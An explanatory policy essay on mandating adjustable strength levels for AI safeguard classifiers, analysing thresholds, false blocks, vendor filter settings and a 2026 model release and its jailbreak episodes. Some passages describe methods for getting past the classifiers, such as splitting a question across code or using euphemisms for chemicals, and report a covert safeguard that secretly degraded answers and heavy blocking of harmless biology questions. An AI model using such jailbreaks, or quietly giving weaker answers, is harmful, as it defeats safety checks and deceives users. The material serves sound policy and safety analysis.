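# Should regulators mandate adjustable strength levels for AI safeguards?

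## What an adjustable safeguard is and how its strength is measured

A safeguard is a measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, for example with making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers. Companies that offer AI models to the public usually put several safeguards around each model. Some of these are adjustable, meaning the company can make them stricter or looser without retraining the model. The most common adjustable safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores requests or answers by how harmful they look and blocks those that score above a chosen value, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the safeguard stricter.

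Once a safeguard has settings, a regulator can make rules about them. A mandate for adjustable strength levels could take three forms, separately or together. The lightest would require only that the settings exist, so that a company facing a new danger can tighten its safeguards without training a new model. A stricter form would group models, users or uses that it treats as equally dangerous into risk tiers, and fix a minimum setting for each tier. The strictest would let the regulator order a company to change a setting.

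Different mandates require different kinds of measurement. If companies only have to offer adjustable settings, an inspector just needs to check that the settings exist and that changing them has an effect. A minimum setting requires a scale that means the same thing at every company, because a rule requiring "high" has no clear meaning until someone defines what "high" must stop. A regulator that orders a company to move from one setting to another needs some estimate of how the change will affect attackers and everyone else. The company that has to comply may be the developer, which trains the model, or the operator, which runs a product or service on it, though one company is often both.

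### The layers around a model

No single safeguard stops everything, so companies use several together. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of systems that combine a safety-trained model with filters on inputs and outputs and other monitors. Safety training has no setting to adjust. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and if it refuses too few requests or too many, the developer has to train it further. The adjustable settings are in the filters and monitors outside the model.

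A classifier's threshold is one adjustable setting. The list of topics it looks for is another, though it can be slower to change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains classifiers on artificial examples that follow a written "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Adding a topic presumably means retraining the classifier, but not Claude. When the classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it, let the answer through with a warning for the operator, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. The company can also adjust its monitoring, by changing which accounts get a closer look and how long it keeps records, and its access checks, which decide who may use the model at all. Access checks also make trusted access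 possible, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has verified.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogued twenty ways of governing AI at the moment of use and found that fifteen of them, including output filtering, account tracing, access control and rate limits, rest on technology that a major provider runs in production. Some of these controls already vary by customer. Anthropic caps a customer in its lowest usage tier at 50 requests a minute and one in its highest at 4,000. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but a customer can, with approval, have its content left out of them.

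A technology can be in production and still fail against some adversaries. Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, from an ordinary user to a state that runs the model itself, and judged output filtering adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. Filtering does worst when the adversary can alter the model, which limits all three mandates to models that companies host. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with a copy can run it without a classifier, and neither the developer nor a regulator can adjust the safeguards on that copy.

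### Misses, false blocks and the trade-off between them

A safeguard with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful request that it lets through, and a false block is a harmless request that it stops. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines the rule for a text *y* with risk score *S(y)* and a threshold *τ*. The safeguard passes *y* if *S(y) ≤ τ* and blocks it otherwise. The miss rate is the probability that a harmful text passes, and the false-block rate is the probability that a harmless text is blocked. Lowering *τ* can turn passes into blocks but never the reverse, so it can't increase misses or reduce false blocks.

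A made-up example shows how lopsided the tradeoff can be. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has three settings.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Misses | False-block rate | False blocks | Extra false blocks per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 30 | 0.05% | about 500 | 7 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 0.5% | about 5,000 | 225 |
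| High | 99 | 1 | 5% | about 50,000 | 5,000 |

The last column matters most because it shows how many more harmless requests are blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. Going from no classifier to the low setting blocks about seven harmless requests for every harmful one stopped. Going from medium to high stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful one. Deciding whether that trade-off is justified requires weighing what those nine requests could have led to against the effects of blocking the 45,000 harmless ones.

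Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost ten thousand to one, so a safeguard that wrongly blocks even a tiny share of harmless requests will block far more of them than harmful ones. About one in eight blocked requests is harmful on the low setting, and only about one in 500 on the high setting. A block on the high setting is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request.

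On a graph with the false-block rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests stopped on the vertical axis, the three settings are points on a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. It climbs steeply at first because the crudest harmful requests score high and are easy to separate from harmless ones. It flattens because the last few look much like a chemistry student's homework, and catching them requires lowering the threshold into a range that contains many harmless requests. A developer may decide to lower it that far anyway. The band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones is its safety margin.

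Changing the threshold moves a company along this curve, while building a better classifier gives it a different curve, and the gain can be large. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The newer system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial where it scored real conversations without blocking any, and their human testers found it harder to break than the other versions they tried. A company cannot get this improvement by changing its threshold, because any change that cuts refusals also lets more harm through.

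The improvement came from changes in design. The old system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and neither saw what the other was checking. Some attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the request. The replacement was a combined classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was stronger but used about 50% more computing power, so the team put a lighter classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass on only the suspicious part, roughly a tenth in one version. Later they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a very small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power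 of the version that ran the combined classifier on all traffic.

Two details of this work matter for anyone drafting a rule. First, the team chose thresholds by finding the score at which a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They then compared how well different systems withstood attack at that shared refusal rate, because a fixed score such as 0.7 would mean something different for each classifier. Second, a two-stage system has two thresholds. In the version with two classifiers, the team set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, since a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. They used the 0.1% figure for the second stage, where a false alarm denies a user an answer. A regulator setting a threshold for this system would have to specify which stage it applies to.

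### The settings that cloud providers already sell

Operators who rent models from the large cloud companies can already adjust some safeguards. Google's *Safety settings* describes five filters for the Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Google's models. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. An operator can set each filter to off, "block few", "block some" or "block most", but Google always blocks content that endangers children, whatever the settings. Amazon's Bedrock service has filter strengths of none, low, medium and high, which AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* ties to the classifier's confidence. On low, the filter blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, and on high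 it blocks everything except content classified as harmless. Microsoft gives customers of its Foundry service thresholds for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

The labels look alike and do not match.

| Service | Strictest setting | Loosest setting short of off | What the filter grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (Google) | Block most | Block few | How probable it is that the content is unsafe |
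| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | High | Low | How confident the classifier is that the content is harmful |
| Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft) | Low | High | How severe the content is |

"High" is the strictest setting at Amazon and the loosest at Microsoft, because Amazon names the strength of the filter while Microsoft names the severity at which the filter starts to act. Microsoft's "low" setting therefore catches mild content and everything worse. Microsoft's 2026 documentation labels the settings backwards. It says that the low setting flags content "at low severity and above" but, in the same row of the table, calls it the least restrictive. It calls the setting that flags only the most severe content the most restrictive. Microsoft repeats the mistake on the page that defines the severity levels. An earlier page, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, correctly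 described filtering low, medium and high severity content as the "strictest" configuration.

Microsoft advises customers to start restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds", and to adjust downward after testing. But a customer who took that literally would start with the weakest filter and tighten it over time. A law that required every operator to run its filters at "high" would impose Amazon's strictest setting and Microsoft's loosest.

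Filters can also grade content by the probability that it is harmful or by the severity of the harm. In Google's example, a classifier may be surer that "The robot punched me" is unsafe than that "The robot slashed me up" is, though a reader may find the second sentence worse. A filter that uses probability alone ranks a likely insult above a possible request for help with a pathogen. That is the wrong order for the improbable but very grave harms that a safety regulator would worry about most. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for Google's business platform, describes filters that produce both scores, each from 0 to 1 and divided into four levels. By default, software that calls these filters blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level, but the platform's web console uses only the probability score. Two employees of one company can therefore choose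 the same level for the same model and get different protection if one sets it in code and the other in the console.

Finding out which setting is in force also takes some care. On Microsoft's platform, an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can have its own settings, and these completely replace those of the underlying model. A company could put a strict violence filter on its model but run an agent on that model with a looser filter, or with no check on what the agent sends to its tools. An operator can also override the standing configuration for a single request by naming a different one. An inspector who looked only at the model's settings could miss both the agent's settings and these overrides.

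Requiring providers to offer settings would change little for ordinary content moderation, because the largest providers already offer them. Requiring a minimum setting would change more. Google's adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 because Google considers the models safe enough without them. Microsoft's default is medium, according to its *Configure content filters*, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off entirely, so Microsoft in effect enforces its own minimum. But most of the categories these filters cover, such as hate speech and sexual content, are far from the weapons and cyberattacks that motivate most proposals for AI safety rules. For those dangers, the developer generally sets the strength itself, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 at several safeguard strengths in 2026. Among the four providers that Ansari examined,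 only Amazon and Google offered operators a filter with adjustable thresholds. OpenAI supplied a free classifier that operators could choose to call, and Anthropic enforced its policy on its own servers.

### Comparing products

If every vendor used the same words in the same direction, two filters set to "high" could still differ enormously, because the classifiers behind them differ. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* is one of the few attempts to put commercial products side by side. All of its authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested. They ran filters from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and Enkrypt, along with several open-source classifiers and general-purpose models acting as moderators, on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts were chosen to look suspicious, such as medical or legal questions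 full of alarming words. The score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a filter both for catching what it should and for leaving the rest alone. A selection of the results for the commercial filters:

| Filter | SAGE (attacks) | WildJailbreak (attacks) | PHTest (harmless but suspicious) | Awesome (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
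| Amazon Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.917 | 0.777 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.920 | 0.993 |

Azure's filter almost never blocked a harmless prompt, but it also almost never stopped an attack from the SAGE set. Its F1 on SAGE was 0.010, which means it caught about one attack in 200 if every prompt in the set is harmful. Bedrock's filter stopped most of the attacks but scored an F1 of only 0.112 on one collection of everyday prompts. If all of those prompts are harmless, it let through only about 6% of them.

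These numbers should not be read as a ranking. The tables give one score per product and test, which is a single point on each product's curve, and the same filter could have scored differently at another setting. Scope may also explain part of Azure's result, since Microsoft's severity thresholds cover four kinds of content, whereas the moderation policy that Kuamr and colleagues gave to the general-purpose models covers ten, including fraud, defamation and weapons of mass destruction. Enkrypt also has a commercial interest in the results. Its staff created the SAGE set and assembled two of the other four attack sets for this study, and its filter scored 1.000 and 0.986 on those two. Even so, filters sold for the same purpose behaved in nearly opposite ways on the same prompts, and bias in the choice of tests could not plausibly explain a gap between 0.010 and 0.9.

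The paper's main claim is that any attempt to reduce misses must make the system less useful, block more harmless requests or slow it down. This is true of moving one filter's threshold, as in the three-setting example, but it is too strong as a claim about filters in general, and the paper's own tables contradict it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step, outscored Mistral Large with the same kind of prompt on all ten test sets and was slightly faster on average. Enkrypt's filter outscored that of Guardrails AI on all ten and was several times faster. Anthropic's new classifiers are another counterexample, since they provide stronger protection than the old ones with fewer refusals and at lower cost. If stricter filtering always made a system worse for users, a regulator could only choose how much of one to trade for the other. A regulator who knows that better filters exist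 can also ask why a company is still using a worse one.

The result also depends on the test. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) contains 275 harmful tasks set in ordinary professional work, such as writing a legal memo that plays down a client's violations or a tax plan that hides money from the authorities. Of two specialised safeguard models given the instructions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% and Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. Rates also varied by sector. gpt-oss-safeguard caught between 30.3% (government) and 83.3% (information), and Qwen3Guard caught none of the manufacturing tasks. The comparison slightly favours gpt-oss-safeguard, which received a written policy suited to the test, while Qwen3Guard works from fixed categories. Three general-purpose models given a similar policy caught between 88% and 92% of the same tasks, so the tasks were detectable. A regulator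 can therefore learn little from a 90% catch rate, like that of the medium setting in the example, without knowing which test set the company used and the false-block rate at which it measured the catch rate.

### Strength against people who try again

A deeper limitation of catch rates is that they measure performance on a fixed batch of requests, while a determined attacker can keep trying new ones. In the three-setting example, if each attempt succeeds independently at the miss rate in the table, an attacker has a better than even chance of success after two attempts on low, where the miss rate is 30%, seven on medium, and 69 on high. Making 69 attempts might take an afternoon. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal. They are looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole class of harmful tasks, which they can reuse and pass on. Monitoring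 can limit repeated attempts. A company that closes an account after a few flags can keep an attacker from ever reaching the 69th attempt, which is one reason why a threshold's strength cannot be judged apart from the layers around it.

Developers therefore measure resistance to attack separately, usually by paying people to break the safeguard and recording how much effort they need. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, participants looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer. A method that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

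Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers, or about 19 per million. They found two in 226,000 queries to the new classifier, which reads request and answer together, or about nine per million. Four of the methods that beat the old system worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the new system, and it took 100 hours to find. Both systems refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations at the thresholds used, so they would have scored the same on a scale that counted only false blocks, even though the new system was apparently much harder to break.

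This comparison is tentative because the numbers are small. The 100 hours comes from one person's discovery, participants reported their own hours, and the two systems protected different Claude models, although the team argues that this made little difference. On the final system, which flags 0.05% of live traffic, more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is a good result, but it also depends on who made the attempts. An intermediate version with two classifiers had passed the same test, and expert attackers outside the paid programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

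A break-in can also be partial. The tricks that get past a classifier tend to make the model perform worse, because it has to reason through riddles or scrambled text. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who uses these tricks gets help from a weaker model, so a safeguard that forces every attacker to use them is useful even when it fails to block the attack. But the gap between the two attacks shows that some weaken the model much less than others, and nothing prevents someone from finding one that weakens it even less. Bengio and colleagues report that developers across the industry are improving their resistance to attack, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. A figure such as "100 hours" therefore holds for a certain group of attackers using the tools of a certain year, and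 a regulator who wrote it into a rule would need someone to repeat the test as the tools improve.

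## How one model was released at several safeguard strengths in 2026

The closest thing to a trial of adjustable safeguards ran from June to November 2026. Anthropic released one model at several safeguard strengths, tightened the safeguards after the US government stepped in, and then loosened them in stages. Most of the facts come from Anthropic, which had an interest in selling the model and reassuring officials, so outside tests and critics' accounts are useful even where they are small or partial.

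### One model under two names

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for members of its Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic's launch announcement described classifiers that screen Fable 5 for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Glasswing members got the model with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic also planned a trusted-access version for a few biology researchers.

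| Version | Who could use it | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing | Vetted defenders and infrastructure providers | Off | On |
| Planned biology version | Selected researchers | On | Off |

The strength of the safeguards depended on both the topic and the user, so no single scale of low, medium and high describes this arrangement. Monitoring was the same for everyone. Anthropic kept records of all traffic to these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

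The public version was deliberately strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the fullest explanation, sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. Some are plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find flaws in code, which could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifiers block both kinds, and they also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

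A wide margin reduces misses and also helps protect against weak jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly more out of a model than its classifiers should allow, and with a wide margin the extra content is probably harmless.

Building more precise classifiers before releasing the model would have delayed it by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, but it still lacked a classifier good enough to do without the margin.

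The safeguards were least selective in biology. Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer confident that this was enough. The new model had beaten specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies, and a similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In a guide for developers, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would fall back "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity".

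In launch tests, the cybersecurity classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to get around them. Outsiders in a paid programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute "made progress towards one" in a short testing period, according to the launch announcement. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a more worrying account based on Anthropic's own technical documentation. The institute had a working jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days it had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

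### Under 5% of sessions, or 43 questions out of 120

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so the share of sessions with a false block must be lower.

A small outside test produced a figure about seven times as large. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same set-up, so neither the questions nor the testing software can explain the blocks.

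| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes.

Both figures can be right. Anthropic counted sessions of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with biology. The test counted questions, half of them from the four subjects where all the blocks occurred. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 60 questions in those subjects, or 72%. If each session with a question in those subjects had a 72% chance of a fallback, and nothing else caused fallbacks, a 5% rate would mean that about 7% of sessions included such a question. The company's average covers both a programmer who might use Fable 5 for weeks without noticing the classifiers and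 a biology teacher who could barely use it.

The test is too small for finer conclusions. It used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample, and a subject with no blocks in 15 questions could still have a true block rate of nearly one in five. The four-question gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance. But larger outside tests found the same pattern. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

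The Vals AI result conflicts with the zero for computer security in the 120-question test. The exam questions covered concepts, and the classifier may have been screening for practical work. That would fit the experience of Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, who told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work such as incident response and intrusion detection. Osmani, a software engineer, lost access to the stronger model while building a statistics calculator for clinical trials.

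To the student who asked the giraffe question, the block was clearly an error, but Anthropic had chosen to reroute nearly all of biology, so the classifier worked as the company intended. The technical documentation for a later version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition leaves out the whole safety margin, which consists of harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. A regulator that asks for a false-block rate should therefore specify that it covers all blocked harmless requests, including those the company meant to block.

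### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that acted without notifying users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the release, readers found a paragraph about the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests.

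AI researchers reacted angrily. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a work tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried to do the same. Anthropic backed down within a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to Willison, a software developer who followed the reversal, flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and customers' software would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

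Hiding a safeguard keeps attackers from learning from its refusals, but makes the safeguard's mistakes more harmful. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or go to another model, while someone who gets a deliberately poor answer without notice may build on it. Once users know that this can happen, they have reason to doubt good answers too.

Hidden safeguards are also very hard to detect from outside. Because this one affected 0.03% of traffic, a tester would have to send about 2,300 typical requests for an even chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have to recognise that the answer was deliberately weak. The public found out about the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it.

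### The June order and the new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. CNAS called the order the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

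The two sides described the cause differently. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had done so too, and that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic did not mention such a delay in its account. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic at first called the bypass narrow and said the government had offered only "verbal evidence". The severity was still in dispute when CNAS published its analysis on June 26.

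Anthropic later tested what the bypass had produced and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company concluded that the bypass had unlocked only requests within the safety margin, which are routine defensive work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of practitioners considered the government's controls misguided. The government's caution is easier to understand given what it knew on June 12. Anthropic did not publish its comparison with weaker models until June 30, and an official reading the original report could not have known how much more the same method might unlock.

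If Anthropic is right, the margin worked as intended and the government shut down the model anyway. A wide margin also means outsiders will find and report more bypasses, because each additional harmless request a company blocks is another way to get a "blocked" answer out of its model. A regulator that treated every bypass as a failure would give companies a reason to keep their margins thin. CNAS asked the government to set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, judge their severity and respond in proportion, and Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

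The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a small set of US organisations on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 reopened to the public on July 1. Mythos 5, which relied on an access check in place of some of Fable 5's classifiers, returned first, presumably because officials knew who was using it.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the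 old safeguards were also that strong, it is not obvious why the public had to wait for the new ones.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test after its return, roughly 10 points less than in June. Mercor, which runs the test, attributed the drop mainly to the new classifier. If the whole drop came from handing tasks to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, the change would have affected about half of the tasks. This estimate is rough because one block partway through a long task can spoil all of it. Scores on other professional work hardly changed.

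The June order governed who could use the model and set no strength for its safeguards, but it led to a stricter safeguard. In effect, the government got a change of setting on demand, as it would have under the strictest form of mandate. But it had to use a much cruder power to do so, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### Loosening from August to November

Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards on August 7. In the company's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could again ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Over several weeks, the company revised the classifier's written rules to exempt harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier, rather than simply adjusting a setting. A regulator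 that orders a change like this should expect to wait for it.

Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous research, but the announcement doesn't give a miss rate. Without one, the 85% figure doesn't show whether fallbacks fell because the classifier became more accurate, more permissive or both.

By then, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the Opus 4.8 used at launch. Anthropic said that Opus 5 could not give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5. Still, a safeguard that works by fallback depends on the fallback model, so a company can weaken the safeguard by upgrading that model without changing the classifier. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) noted that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests on the next version, Fable 5.1, happened on the fallback model.

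Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gave the company's figure as a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described it as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users, which is a different claim. Anthropic explained in the system card that it now allowed more work on code at every level of access. Part of the 60% therefore came from a change of policy, since permitting tasks that were previously forbidden reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling good requests from bad.

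The safeguards on Fable 5.1 remained fairly strict. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, and the model's classifiers still fired more readily than those on Opus 5. Anthropic faced commercial pressure to loosen the safeguards further. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

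Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again described one underlying model released under two names. The public version had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations that wanted Mythos had to apply.

Three weeks later, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two separate measures. The first was a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model against theft and make it behave as intended, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for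 latest frontier model to address security*, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

In June the company had responded to a similar shortfall by widening the margin and releasing the model. In November it held its models back. It may have judged that even the strictest usable setting would miss too many harmful requests, or that a setting strict enough to catch them would block too much ordinary work for the product to be worth releasing. Amodei's words are consistent with either explanation. Either problem would limit what any rule about settings can achieve, because changing the setting helps only if at least one available setting is good enough.

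### What a regulator could and could not see

A regulator with no special access could have learned a fair amount. Fallback notices were visible, so anyone could send harmless questions and count the blocks, which is how the 120-question test worked. Public benchmarks also revealed the July tightening quickly. Users had complained that the returning model was less intelligent, and by paddo's account an outside benchmark company took a day to establish that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding, but not how much more.

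The paired release also allowed an unusually clean measurement of the safeguards' effect, because Fable and Mythos are the same model and any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. Outsiders could not run the same comparison in June because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. A regulator with access to both versions could run it after every change.

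CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the June order, so it saw more than the public did. Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Johnson reported that by the end of November the company had also brought in evaluators from the testing group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had given them "employee-like access" to its models. All of this was voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

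Anthropic did not publish much of the information that a minimum setting would depend on. It did not announce how many of the fallbacks behind the 5% figure were correct, or give the width of the safety margin in a unit that another company could use. Misses in real traffic are even harder to measure, because a request that fools the classifier triggers no notice, and even Anthropic would find it only by searching its 30 days of records. The classifiers also run on Anthropic's servers, where the company can retune them at any time without changing the model's name. An inspector who tested Fable 5 on July 31 and again on August 8 would have found very different biology safeguards.

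## Writing the rule as a best-available-technology requirement

After months of close attention to Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic could say how many harmful requests its safeguards missed. Environmental regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they could seldom trace damage in a river to one factory's pipe. Legislators responded with best-available-technology rules, which require factories to cut pollution as much as the best methods in practical use do. To apply such a rule, a regulator needs to know what good equipment can do, which is usually easier to find out than how much pollution is safe.

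### How the American rules turn a technology into a number

The US Clean Water Act is the best-known example. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sort polluters into classes and work out, in amounts of pollutants, how far each class could cut its discharges with the best technology. In practice, EPA engineers study an industry such as paper-making, choose a model technology and calculate what a mill that ran it well would still discharge. Permit writers then put that figure in the permit of every mill in the class as its limit, and each mill can meet it with whatever equipment it likes.

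Cost matters more in some parts of the Act than in others. Under the "best practicable" grade, the EPA must weigh the total cost of a technology against the benefits of reducing pollution. Under the stricter grade, which the U.S. Code calls "best available technology economically achievable", cost is one of several factors, along with the age of the equipment and its energy use. New plants must match the best demonstrated technology because they can build controls in from the start.

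The Clean Air Act requires large new or expanded plants to use the "best available control technology" in areas that already meet air-quality standards. Under the definition in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2023), the permitting authority decides the largest emissions reduction each plant can achieve, after considering energy, environmental and economic effects. The EPA has long recommended a top-down method, in which the applicant lists every available control, drops any that would not work at the site and ranks the rest by how much pollution they remove. The authority then requires the strongest, unless the applicant shows that its costs or side effects rule it out. An equivalent rule for AI would require a new decision for every model launch.

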